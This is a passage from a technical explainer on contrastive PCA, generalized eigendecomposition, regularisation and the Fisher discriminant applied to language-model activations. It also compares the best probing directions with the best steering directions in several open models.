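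The argument also needs a qualification in a transformer, because normalisation divides each residual-stream activation by a measure of its size. Stretching one direction changes that size by a different factor for each token, which later layers can't fully undo. The learned weights that multiply the coordinates after the division are a linear change, which the next layer could absorb. Generalized eigendecomposition therefore gives the same readings before and after those weights, but not necessarily before and after the division.

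The relative scale of the two datasets also no longer affects the ranking of directions. Multiplying the whole baseline covariance by 2 halves every ratio but doesn't change their order. In contrastive PCA, that multiplication has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$, which is why *Efficient Image Splicing Localization via Contrastive Feature Extraction* presents the ratio as a way to avoid sweeping over values of $\alpha$.

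### Where the two methods meet

The two objectives are connected by one line of algebra:

$$v^\top(C_{\text{task}}-\alpha C_{\text{base}})\,v=\big(\rho(v)-\alpha\big)\;v^\top C_{\text{base}}\,v .$$

The baseline variance on the right is positive, so the contrastive score has the same sign as $\rho(v)-\alpha$. Let $\rho_1$ be the largest ratio. When $\alpha$ is below $\rho_1$, at least one direction scores above zero, so the largest eigenvalue of $C_{\text{task}}-\alpha C_{\text{base}}$ is positive. When $\alpha$ is above $\rho_1$, every direction scores below zero. When $\alpha=\rho_1$, the largest eigenvalue is zero, and only directions with ratio $\rho_1$ attain it. At this value of $\alpha$, contrastive PCA and generalized eigendecomposition therefore have the same leading direction, as Chen and colleagues also note.

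More generally, the number of positive eigenvalues in contrastive PCA equals the number of generalized eigenvalues above $\alpha$. If the columns of $V$ are the generalized eigenvectors, then $V^\top(C_{\text{task}}-\alpha C_{\text{base}})V$ is diagonal with entries $\rho_i-\alpha$, and this change of coordinates preserves the number of positive eigenvalues by Sylvester's law of inertia. In the three-direction example, two directions score above zero at $\alpha=2$, and two have ratios above 2.

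Abid and colleagues plot task variance against baseline variance. Generalized eigendecomposition picks the point on the lower-right edge of the plotted region where the tangent passes through the origin.

Carilli and colleagues treat contrastive PCA as a rough approximation to the ratio, which they derive from a Taylor expansion under an assumption they call strong. They simulated data in which the two sets share their variance in two directions and the task has much more variance in a third. Maximizing the ratio revealed the third direction, but contrastive PCA missed it over a wide range of $\alpha$. On 10,000 samples with 1,000 features, maximizing the ratio took a few seconds, while contrastive PCA with its sweep over $\alpha$ took almost two minutes.

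Their statement that contrastive PCA can fail at every $\alpha$ is too strong for the leading direction. If both methods use the same covariance matrices, contrastive PCA must return the same vector as the ratio at $\alpha=\rho_1$. A failure must therefore come from the values of $\alpha$ tried, the later components, or other steps in the software. The ratio is also not necessarily what an analyst of activations wants, because it amounts to contrastive PCA at a single contrast weight, the largest at which any direction still scores zero. In the three-direction example that weight is 50, but the task signal comes first only at weights between 0.94 and 4.98.

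### Faint directions and the baseline ridge

The variance ratios in the example are $100/98=1.02$ for formatting, $10/2=5$ for the task signal and $0.05/0.001=50$ for the nearly silent direction. Generalized eigendecomposition correctly ranks formatting last, but it ranks the nearly silent direction first, although that direction holds only 0.05% of the task variance. Its high ratio could reflect a real effect, rounding error or a few odd examples.

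The standard protection is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to the baseline covariance, replacing $C_{\text{base}}$ with $C_{\text{base}}+\gamma I$. For a unit vector this adds $\gamma$ to the denominator:

$$\rho_\gamma(v)=\frac{v^\top C_{\text{task}}\,v}{v^\top C_{\text{base}}\,v+\gamma}.$$

The baseline ridge $\gamma$ has the same effect as adding independent noise of variance $\gamma$ to every coordinate of the baseline. The ridge hardly changes the score in directions where the baseline variance is much larger than $\gamma$. In directions where the baseline variance is much smaller than $\gamma$, the score is close to the task variance divided by $\gamma$, so the method ranks those directions as plain PCA would.

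| $\gamma$ | Shared formatting | Task signal | Nearly silent direction | Top component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 5.00 | 50 | Nearly silent |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 4.98 | 4.55 | Task signal |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 4.76 | 0.50 | Task signal |
| 1 | 1.01 | 3.33 | 0.05 | Task signal |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.005 | Formatting |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.00005 | Formatting |

As $\gamma$ increases, the task signal overtakes the nearly silent direction at $\gamma\approx0.009$, where $10/(2+\gamma)=0.05/(0.001+\gamma)$. Formatting overtakes the task signal at $\gamma\approx8.7$, where $10/(2+\gamma)=100/(98+\gamma)$. For very large $\gamma$ the denominators are nearly equal, so the method ranks directions by task variance, as plain PCA does.

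The usable range of $\gamma$ spans a factor of almost 1,000, compared with about 5 for $\alpha$. This is encouraging for the ratio, but the margin depends on these made-up variances, and is large here because the nearly silent direction has so little task variance.

However, adding the ridge removes the invariance. The identity matrix is tied to one choice of coordinates, so $\gamma=0.1$ has a different effect after rescaling. With the nearly silent direction recorded on the scale 15 times larger, its score at $\gamma=0.1$ is $11.25/(0.225+0.1)\approx35$, and it ranks first again. No choice of regularisation avoids this completely, because a direction is faint only relative to others on a common scale, and a method that ignores scale cannot identify it as faint. An analyst who adds a ridge assumes that the model's own coordinates provide a reasonable scale, an assumption that Burns and colleagues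 questioned.

### Ways to stabilise the baseline covariance

A ridge or a similar correction is often necessary anyway. When there are fewer baseline activations than dimensions, some directions have zero measured baseline variance, so the ratio along them is infinite or undefined. Correction methods differ in how they set the amount of correction and in what they assume about the data.

To choose a fixed ridge, an analyst has to know how small a baseline variance is too small to trust, and that threshold depends on the units of the matrix. Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, use the ratio to guide the fine-tuning of language models and add 0.01 to the diagonal of the baseline matrix in all their experiments. Their formula sums over tokens without dividing by the number of tokens, and they sampled 2,000 texts of at least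 128 tokens each, so their ridge is equivalent to adding less than 0.0000001 to the diagonal of an averaged covariance. This makes the matrix safe to invert, the only purpose they state, but it offers little protection against directions with tiny baseline variance unless the activations themselves are very small.

Shrinkage sets the ridge relative to the data. It replaces the baseline covariance with

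$$(1-\delta)\,C_{\text{base}}+\delta\,\bar\lambda I,$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue of $C_{\text{base}}$ and $\delta$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Cohen recommends $\delta=1\%$ as a starting point for brain recordings, having found that it helps with noisy data and barely changes the results on clean data. In the example the average eigenvalue is 33.3, so 1% shrinkage acts like a ridge of about 0.34, and the task signal wins comfortably.

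Carilli and colleagues prefer an added ridge to a weighted mixture with the identity, partly because the mixture changes the overall scale of the baseline. This change of scale affects the reported ratios but not the choice of directions. Dividing the formula above by $1-\delta$ gives $C_{\text{base}}+\gamma I$ with $\gamma=\delta\bar\lambda/(1-\delta)$, and multiplying the baseline covariance by a constant does not change the eigenvectors.

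Setting shrinkage as a percentage of the average eigenvalue assumes that this average is typical of the directions of interest. Massive activations can make that assumption badly wrong. If a single component holds 97% of the variance, as in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B with the first token included, 1% shrinkage adds about a third of the average variance of the remaining directions. If it holds 99.7%, as in Qwen-2.5-7B even without the first token, 1% shrinkage adds more than three times that average, and the method may be close to plain PCA in most of the space.

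Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage estimates $\delta$ from the data, using the value that should minimise the average squared error in the entries of the covariance matrix. It doesn't assume a particular distribution, but it does treat the samples as independent, which neighbouring tokens of one text are not. Oracle-approximating shrinkage is designed to minimise the same error but also assumes that the data are Gaussian. This improves the estimate in small samples if the assumption holds, but massive activations are very far from Gaussian.

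Both formulas are designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, not to keep faint directions from ranking first. For 1,000 independent Gaussian samples from the example's baseline, the Ledoit–Wolf fraction is about 0.3%, equivalent to a ridge of 0.1, and the task signal ranks first. For 100,000 samples, it is about 0.003%, equivalent to a ridge of 0.001, and the nearly silent direction ranks first again. The formula shrinks less because more data make the covariance estimate more accurate, but the direction is as faint as before.

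The last remedy is to reduce the data by PCA first and compute ratios only among the components kept. Cohen suggests this for recordings with hundreds of channels, and only when the direct method gives unsatisfactory results. It works only if the signal has enough variance to be kept. In the example, keeping two components of the pooled data removes the direction with almost no variance, so the task signal has the highest ratio, but keeping only one removes the task signal too. Even a mild reduction can do harm. Carilli and colleagues found that the original contrastive PCA software, when given 1,200 features, first reduces them to 1,000 by PCA, and that this led to a poor projection in their simulation. A ridge is gentler because it lowers the score of a weak signal with a high ratio but doesn't remove the signal.

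Cohen also describes choosing the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best brings out an effect of interest. A value chosen for one effect may hide another. When there is no such effect to measure, it is sensible to check whether the leading directions stay the same over a wide range of $\gamma$.

### Generalized contrastive PCA

De Oliveira and colleagues proposed another way to remove $\alpha$. Their generalized contrastive PCA divides the difference of the two variances by their sum:

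$$g(v)=\frac{v^\top(C_{\text{task}}-C_{\text{base}})\,v}{v^\top(C_{\text{task}}+C_{\text{base}})\,v}.$$

The score ranges from −1, for a direction that varies only on the baseline, to 1, for a direction that varies only on the task. Swapping the two sets reverses its sign, so the score suits comparisons where neither set is a background for the other, such as sleep and wakefulness.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the baseline variance gives

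$$g(v)=\frac{\rho(v)-1}{\rho(v)+1}.$$

This expression increases with $\rho$, so the two methods rank directions identically. They also have the same eigenvectors. If $C_{\text{task}}v=\rho C_{\text{base}}v$, then $(C_{\text{task}}-C_{\text{base}})v=(\rho-1)C_{\text{base}}v$ and $(C_{\text{task}}+C_{\text{base}})v=(\rho+1)C_{\text{base}}v$, so $v$ solves the new problem with eigenvalue $(\rho-1)/(\rho+1)$. In the three-direction example, the scores are 0.01, 0.67 and 0.96, and the nearly silent direction still ranks first.

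Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi pointed out in *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition* (2025) that the method solves a generalized eigenvalue problem. De Oliveira and Sjulson agreed in *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets"* (2025). The score $(a-b)/(a+b)$ never falls when the task variance $a$ rises or the baseline variance $b$ falls, so it is monotonic, contrary to an objection by Carilli and colleagues.

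The experiments by de Oliveira and colleagues are therefore also evidence about the ratio. In their simulation with 1,000 samples, where contrastive PCA had failed at $\alpha=1$, generalized contrastive PCA found the low-variance pattern in each of the two datasets. The method, which has no parameter to tune, also separated happy from angry faces and revealed the layout of the rats' track.

Sampling error explains much of this success. It hides small differences between large variances but has a similar relative effect on every ratio. With 1,000 independent Gaussian samples in each set, the ratio along a fixed direction has an error of about 6%. In the example, formatting would have a ratio of $1.02\pm0.06$ and the task signal $5\pm0.3$, so formatting would almost never rank above the task signal by chance, as it can after subtraction. However, the simulation did not test the method's weak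 point, faint directions with high ratios, because its faintest directions had the same true variance in both datasets.

The bounded score can also make a shortage of data hard to notice. With 1,000 task activations and 1,000 baseline activations in a model with 4,096 dimensions, each set spans at most 999 dimensions after centring, and the two spans will usually have no direction in common. Every component then scores exactly 1 or −1, so the ranking is uninformative. The software by de Oliveira and colleagues drops directions in which the combined data do not vary, but this does not solve the problem, because each remaining direction varies in at least one of the sets. The plain ratio gives infinity and zero in the same situation, which makes the problem easier to notice.

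De Oliveira and colleagues also offer versions whose components are perpendicular in the ordinary sense. These take the highest- and lowest-scoring directions in turn, removing each from the space before finding the next, so the later components are no longer the generalized eigenvectors. Woller and colleagues worry that a noisy direction from the low end could restrict the space left for a real signal at the high end. De Oliveira and Sjulson reply that both ends matter in a symmetric comparison. They add that perpendicular components are generally better for reducing dimensions, while the unconstrained ones are better for studying components individually.

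A simpler option for projecting activations onto a subspace is to take the top $k$ generalized eigenvectors and compute a perpendicular basis for their span, for example by the Gram–Schmidt procedure. This does not change the subspace, and the low-scoring directions have no influence on it.

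## What does the Fisher discriminant add when examples are labelled?

Generalized eigendecomposition needs only two sets of activations. When the examples also have labels, such as true and false, an analyst can use the Fisher discriminant, which is the direction along which the means of the two classes differ most relative to the variation within each class. It solves the same kind of eigenvalue problem, with the difference of means in the numerator and the variation within the classes as the baseline, so it needs no separate reference set.

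### Deriving the discriminant

Let $\Delta\mu=\mu_1-\mu_0$ be the difference of means, and let $\pi$ be the share of examples in class 1. The within-class covariance is the weighted average of the two classes' own covariances:

$$\Sigma_W=(1-\pi)\,\Sigma_0+\pi\,\Sigma_1 .$$

For a vector $w$, the reading $w^\top h$ has averages that differ by $w^\top\Delta\mu$ between the classes, and a variance of $w^\top\Sigma_W w$ within them. Their squared separation is

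$$J(w)=\frac{(w^\top\Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma_W w}=\frac{w^\top(\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top)\,w}{w^\top\Sigma_W w}.$$

This is the variance ratio of the previous method with $\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$ in place of $C_{\text{task}}$ and $\Sigma_W$ in place of $C_{\text{base}}$. The best $w$ therefore satisfies

$$\Delta\mu\,(\Delta\mu^\top w)=\rho\,\Sigma_W w .$$

The bracket is a single number, so the left side is a multiple of $\Delta\mu$. If $\rho$ is not zero, $\Sigma_W w$ must be a multiple of $\Delta\mu$ too, which gives

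$$w_F=\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu,\qquad \rho=\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

All other eigenvalues are zero because $\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$ has rank one. With $K$ classes, the numerator becomes the scatter of the class means around the overall mean, and there are at most $K-1$ discriminant directions.

The labels determine the sign of the discriminant direction, which variances alone leave open. Since $w_F^\top\Delta\mu=\rho$ is positive, class 1 always has the higher average reading. But the discriminant finds no direction when the class means coincide, because $\Delta\mu$ is then zero. Contrastive PCA and the variance ratio could still find a direction along which one class varies, say, five times as much as the other.

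### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the within-class covariance is $\Sigma_W=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and the class means differ by $\Delta\mu=(2,1)$. The means are one standard deviation apart along each coordinate, so both coordinates have a squared separation of 1 and are equally informative.

Reading along the difference of means computes $2h_1+h_2$. The first term has a standard deviation of 4 and the second a standard deviation of 1, so most of the noise comes from the first coordinate, and the squared separation is $5^2/17=1.47$. The discriminant is $(2/4,\,1/1)=(0.5,\,1)$, which gives both terms a standard deviation of 1 and raises the squared separation to 2.

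If the readings are Gaussian with the same variance in both classes, these numbers convert directly to AUROC. The difference between a random positive reading and a random negative one has mean $w^\top\Delta\mu$ and variance $2\,w^\top\Sigma_W w$, so

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{J(w)/2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The difference of means gets 0.80 and the discriminant 0.84.

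The gap can be much wider when the variances differ more, as they usually do in a residual stream. In the three-direction example, the formatting and task-signal directions have baseline variances of 98 and 2. If these are also the within-class variances, and the class means differ by 4 along formatting and 3 along the task signal, the difference of means has an AUROC of 0.67, while the discriminant computed from the same labelled data has an AUROC of 0.94.

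### When no other classifier does better

If both classes are Gaussian and share one covariance matrix, the log of the ratio of their densities is

$$\log\frac{p_1(h)}{p_0(h)}=\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}h+\text{constant}.$$

The quadratic terms cancel because the covariances are equal, so the discriminant's reading ranks examples exactly as the density ratio does. No other score, linear or not, therefore has a higher AUROC. A classifier that applies the right threshold to this reading makes the fewest possible errors.

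If the covariances differ, a curved boundary can do better than the discriminant's linear one. For Gaussian classes of equal size, the discriminant still has the highest AUROC of any linear score, because the variance in the AUROC formula becomes $w^\top(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)w$, twice the within-class variance. If the classes aren't Gaussian, it may not have the highest AUROC.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, converges with enough data to the same direction as the Fisher discriminant when the classes are Gaussian and share a covariance. The two directions differ when there are so few examples that a plane separates the training classes perfectly. In that case, the logistic probe approaches the plane with the widest margin as the penalty on its weights shrinks to zero.

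Work on language models has used discriminant analysis in several forms. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) includes it among the estimators for the subspace that holds a concept. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) estimated vectors in Google's Gemma model for 957 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes their estimator as being in the style of linear discriminant analysis. Park and colleagues reported that vectors for hierarchically related concepts, such as "mammal" and "dog", are orthogonal in a specific sense. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that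 the same orthogonality turns up practically everywhere, including where it should not. This objection does not address how well the vectors detect their concepts.

The discriminant can amplify a confound because it uses the classes as their own baseline, treating variation within them as noise and differences between their means as signal. If every true statement in a dataset is one token longer than every false one, length barely varies within a class, and the discriminant gives it a very large weight. The difference of means includes the same confound but doesn't amplify it.

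### The filter and the pattern

It is a mistake to read $w_F$ as the place where the model stores the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, written for researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings and then treat the electrodes with large weights as the ones that pick up the mental process.

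Their simplest counterexample has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are $(1,-1)$, which give the second channel as much weight as the first even though it contains no signal.

In another of their examples, two Gaussian classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The discriminant is proportional to $(1,2)$, so it puts twice as much weight on the channel that doesn't differ between the classes. This weighting improves the reading, whose correlation with the class label is 0.92, against 0.83 for the first channel alone.

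Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, and distinguish it from the pattern, which describes how the measurements move when the signal changes. To get the pattern $a$ from a filter $w$, regress the activations on the reading $s=w^\top h$. Least squares gives

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}=\frac{\Sigma_h w}{w^\top\Sigma_h w},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations, both classes together. So the pattern is the filter multiplied by the covariance, up to scale.

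For the discriminant this multiplication undoes the inverse. The overall covariance is the within-class covariance plus the spread between the two means, $\Sigma_h=\Sigma_W+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$, and therefore

$$\Sigma_h w_F=\big(1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu .$$

The pattern of the discriminant is proportional to the difference of means. In the two-dimensional example with equal classes, multiplying the discriminant $(0.5,1)$ by $\Sigma_h$ gives $(3,1.5)$, which is 1.5 times $\Delta\mu = (2,1)$. Projecting onto $(0.5,1)$ reads the concept best, although the class means differ along $(2,1)$.

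The same relation explains a result from generalized eigendecomposition, where the task added variance only to the first coordinate but the leading eigenvector was $(4,-3)$. That eigenvector is a filter. Multiplying it by the baseline covariance gives the pattern, $(7,0)$, which points along the first coordinate and is the direction contrastive PCA found at $\alpha=1$.

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, prove that the cosine of the angle between the pattern $\Delta\mu$ and the discriminant filter is at least $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_W$ divided by the smallest. The two directions coincide only if $\Delta\mu$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_W$. In the example, $\kappa=4$, so the lower bound is 0.25, while the actual cosine is 0.8.

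Kantorovich's inequality sharpens the lemma by giving a smallest possible cosine of $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(\kappa+1)$. This is exactly 0.8 at $\kappa=4$, so the example has the smallest cosine possible for that covariance. But even the sharper bound is very weak when the variances are very unequal. At $\kappa=10{,}000$ the cosine can be as low as 0.02, an angle of nearly 89 degrees. Pham and colleagues argue that the directions are strongly correlated when the covariance is not extremely anisotropic and a ridge reduces $\kappa$ further. This would need to be measured in any given model.

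### A family between the two, and too few examples

Adding a ridge to the within-class covariance connects the discriminant to the difference of means:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the identity matrix dominates and $w_\lambda$ points along $\Delta\mu$. When $\lambda$ approaches zero and $\Sigma_W$ has an inverse, $w_\lambda$ approaches the discriminant. A natural unit for $\lambda$ is $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, which is 2.5 in the two-dimensional example:

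| $\lambda$ | Direction (second entry set to 1) | Squared separation | AUROC | Cosine with $\Delta\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 1) | 2.00 | 0.841 | 0.80 |
| $0.1\tau$ | (0.59, 1) | 1.99 | 0.841 | 0.84 |
| $\tau$ | (1.08, 1) | 1.76 | 0.826 | 0.96 |
| $10\tau$ | (1.79, 1) | 1.52 | 0.808 | 0.999 |
| ∞ | (2, 1) | 1.47 | 0.804 | 1 |

The table assumes that the covariance is known exactly, so a ridge only lowers accuracy. With real activations, an analyst must estimate the covariance, often from fewer examples than dimensions. The measured variance is then zero in some directions, as with the baseline covariance.

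A very small $\lambda$ then does something quite different from computing the discriminant. Let $v_k$ be the eigenvectors of the measured $\Sigma_W$ with positive eigenvalues $e_k$. As Sadeghi and Becker show,

$$\lambda(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu=\sum_k\frac{\lambda}{e_k+\lambda}\,v_k v_k^\top\Delta\mu\;+\;\Delta\mu_\perp ,$$

where $\Delta\mu_\perp$ is the part of $\Delta\mu$ outside the span of the examples' deviations from their class means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, every term in the sum goes to zero and only $\Delta\mu_\perp$ remains. The method discards the difference between the classes wherever it has seen the examples vary, and keeps the part about whose noise it knows nothing.

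The direction is perpendicular to all the within-class deviations in the training data, so every training example of a class has exactly the same projection onto it, and the classes separate perfectly. The same happens with randomly assigned labels, so a perfect training score is no evidence that the model represents the concept.

Adding a third coordinate to the example shows how a very small $\lambda$ can hurt performance on new data. This coordinate has a true within-class variance of 1 and a mean difference of 0.1, but its variance in the sample is zero. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the method uses only this coordinate, and the AUROC on new examples is 0.53. With $\lambda=\tau$, where $\tau$ is recomputed for three coordinates, the AUROC is 0.83.

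The discriminant can still overfit when there are somewhat more examples than dimensions. With two Gaussian examples per dimension and random labels, the estimated squared separation averages about 4 when the true value is 0, and the discriminant's AUROC on its own training examples is about 0.92. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, does not interpret the discriminant eigenvalues from its full-space analysis because it had between 0.7 and 2.4 examples per dimension. To confirm directions in a smaller subspace, it compares their eigenvalues with those from 1,000 random permutations of the labels and checks classification accuracy by cross-validation.

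### Which member of the family reads best, and which steers best?

The distinction between filter and pattern suggests that a good probe might be a poor steering vector. A steering vector has to move the activations, which differ between the classes along $\Delta\mu$, not along the discriminant. But the formula for the pattern describes only the statistics of activations, not how later layers respond when the activations are changed, so the question needs an experiment.

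Sadeghi and Becker computed $w_\lambda$ in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B for 13 values of $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ to $1{,}000\tau$. They used each of these vectors, and the difference of means, as a probe and for steering. Measuring $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$ matters because $\tau$ is about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

For truthfulness they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false reference answers. The probe used the activation at the last token of a question and answer. They measured steering by the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. The probe used the first 120 words of a review, and the steering prompt was the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". They measured steering here by the change in the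 odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. They estimated all directions on one part of the data and tested them on the rest.

A direction could appear to steer well only because it disturbs the model more, so they compared the directions' steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model equally. They measured the disturbance on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering. They set each direction's strength to give the same small divergence, about 0.001 to 0.003 nats.

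| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Best $\lambda$ for probing | Best $\lambda$ for steering | Steering at $\lambda=\tau$ | Best intermediate direction | The same, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | $\tau$–$3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | $\tau$ | $100\tau$–$316\tau$ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | $0.3\tau$–$\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
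| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | $\tau$ | $10\tau$–$32\tau$ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The last three columns give steering effects as multiples of the effect of the difference of means. A range of $\lambda$ covers the values that are indistinguishable from the best one on the data. For the "best intermediate direction", Sadeghi and Becker chose $\lambda$ on one half of the test data and measured the effect on the other half.

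Probing worked best near $\lambda=\tau$ in all six cases, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The covariance correction clearly improves detection, but only with a heavy ridge. At $\lambda=\tau$ the measured covariance and a multiple of the identity get equal weight, which is 50% shrinkage, far more than the 1% that Cohen recommends. The Llama model has 4,096 dimensions, but only 2,944 answers and 1,000 reviews were used for estimation, so with a light ridge the method would have relied mostly on directions in which those examples did not vary.

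Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much nearer the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda=\tau$ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. The gap between detection and steering is clearest in Gemma, where the difference of means barely detects truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.60, but still changes the model's answers. Most of that vector's length seems to lie in directions unrelated to the concept. Sampling error may be one reason, since the error in an estimated mean is largest in the directions where the activations vary most.

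A simple calculation accounts for most of this. If only the component of a push along $\Delta\mu$ affects the behaviour, the relative effect of $w_\lambda$ is its cosine with $\Delta\mu$ multiplied by how much stronger the push along $w_\lambda$ can be for the same side effect. Near the best probe the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, so the strong correlation that Pham and colleagues expect did not hold in these models. The push along the probe could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which doesn't make up for the low cosine. Across the whole family, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, although the prediction was too low for sentiment and for Gemma.

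### How firm the result is

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model, using a coarser grid of six directions. The steering optimum was closer to the difference of means than the probing optimum was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of the Llama model, where the difference of means did not steer at all. In four of the 59, the best ranges for probing and steering overlapped. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating the activations towards a direction instead of adding it, and the result held in the four cases where the rotation was strong enough to compare.

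The apparent advantage of intermediate directions is much weaker. On sentiment, they steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but they were estimated from long reviews and did not quite fit the short steering prompts. When the directions were estimated from the steering prompts themselves, the gain vanished in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. Gemma's large ratio on truthfulness with matched texts is also misleading, because its denominator, the effect of the difference of means, fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats when the instruction before each question was removed.

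The experiment therefore indicates that the best probe is not the best steering vector, and that better steering vectors lie closer to the difference of means. It doesn't establish that the difference of means itself is the best choice, because the best vector varied with the concept, the layer and the texts. The side effect was measured as a change on neutral sentences, which may differ from the disturbance on the task, and a larger margin for the true answer may not change the model's answer.

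Separation is still relevant to steering. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with the difference of means on 36 datasets of assistant behaviours and personality traits. Behaviours were more reliably steerable when their positive and negative examples separated better along that vector. This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's findings, because they compared different vectors for one concept, whereas Braun compared different behaviours along one kind of vector. Good separation along the difference of means can suggest that a behaviour is steerable, but the vector that best separates a concept's examples can steer more weakly than other vectors.

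### Carrying a probe or a push to another model

Filters and patterns also behave differently under a change of coordinates. Suppose a linear map predicts one model's activations from another's, $h_B\approx M h_A+b$, and a second map predicts in the opposite direction, $h_A\approx M'h_B+b'$. A push $\delta$ in model A becomes $M\delta$ in model B. A reading becomes

$$w^\top h_A\approx(M'^\top w)^\top h_B+\text{constant},$$

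so the filter moves by the transpose of the reverse map. This is the rule that left generalized eigenvalues unchanged under any invertible matrix, now applied between two models.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on 12,800 neutral texts and moved both kinds of vector between their three models. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred difference of means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. Using the wrong rule did severe damage in some cases. Probes moved into Gemma by the rule for steering vectors kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC.

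The evidence that probes transfer better than steering vectors is suggestive at most. AUROC is compressed near its maximum of 1, and correcting for this reduces the number of comparisons in which the probes came out ahead from 11 to 9. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than the neutral ones, which may explain part of the lost steering. Nine of the twelve pairs were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set beforehand.

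### Steering a model towards "I don't know"

For a third concept, the gap between probe and steering vector is small. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They collected one standard answer and five randomly sampled answers per question, then took the difference of means between questions where none of the six answers was correct and questions where at least one was.

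Adding this vector made the models abstain on many of their uncertain errors, the wrong answers they repeated in at most two of five samples. Abstention on these rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. On confident errors, which the models repeated at least four times, it rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. As an unwanted side effect, it also rose by 7, 3 and 1 points on questions the models had answered correctly. Adding a random direction with the same side effect raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7, 9 and 1 points.

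In Llama, the best probe for this concept steered less well than the difference of means, raising abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points instead of 44. The probe and the difference of means were about equal in Qwen (28 and 30 points) and Gemma (18 points each). Cross-validation had chosen heavier ridges for this concept, from $3\tau$ to $32\tau$, so these probes were already part of the way towards the difference of means.

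## How should activations be collected, and how much data is enough?

The methods so far take the task and baseline covariances as given, but in practice an analyst has to estimate them from activations. The choices of layer, tokens, weight for each text and reference point for measuring spread can each create a difference between the two sets or hide a real one. With too few texts, the largest ratio of task variance to baseline variance is also high by chance alone.

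### Layer and token position

The scale and directions of activations change with depth, so each layer needs its own pair of matrices. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compared vectors for analogy-making across the layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT. From layer 32 on, vectors from neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity above 0.95, so choosing one of these layers over another hardly changes the direction. But steering worked best at layer 29, just before these layers. The evidence is weak, since steering only raised the keyword count used to measure its effect from 3.0 to 4.0.

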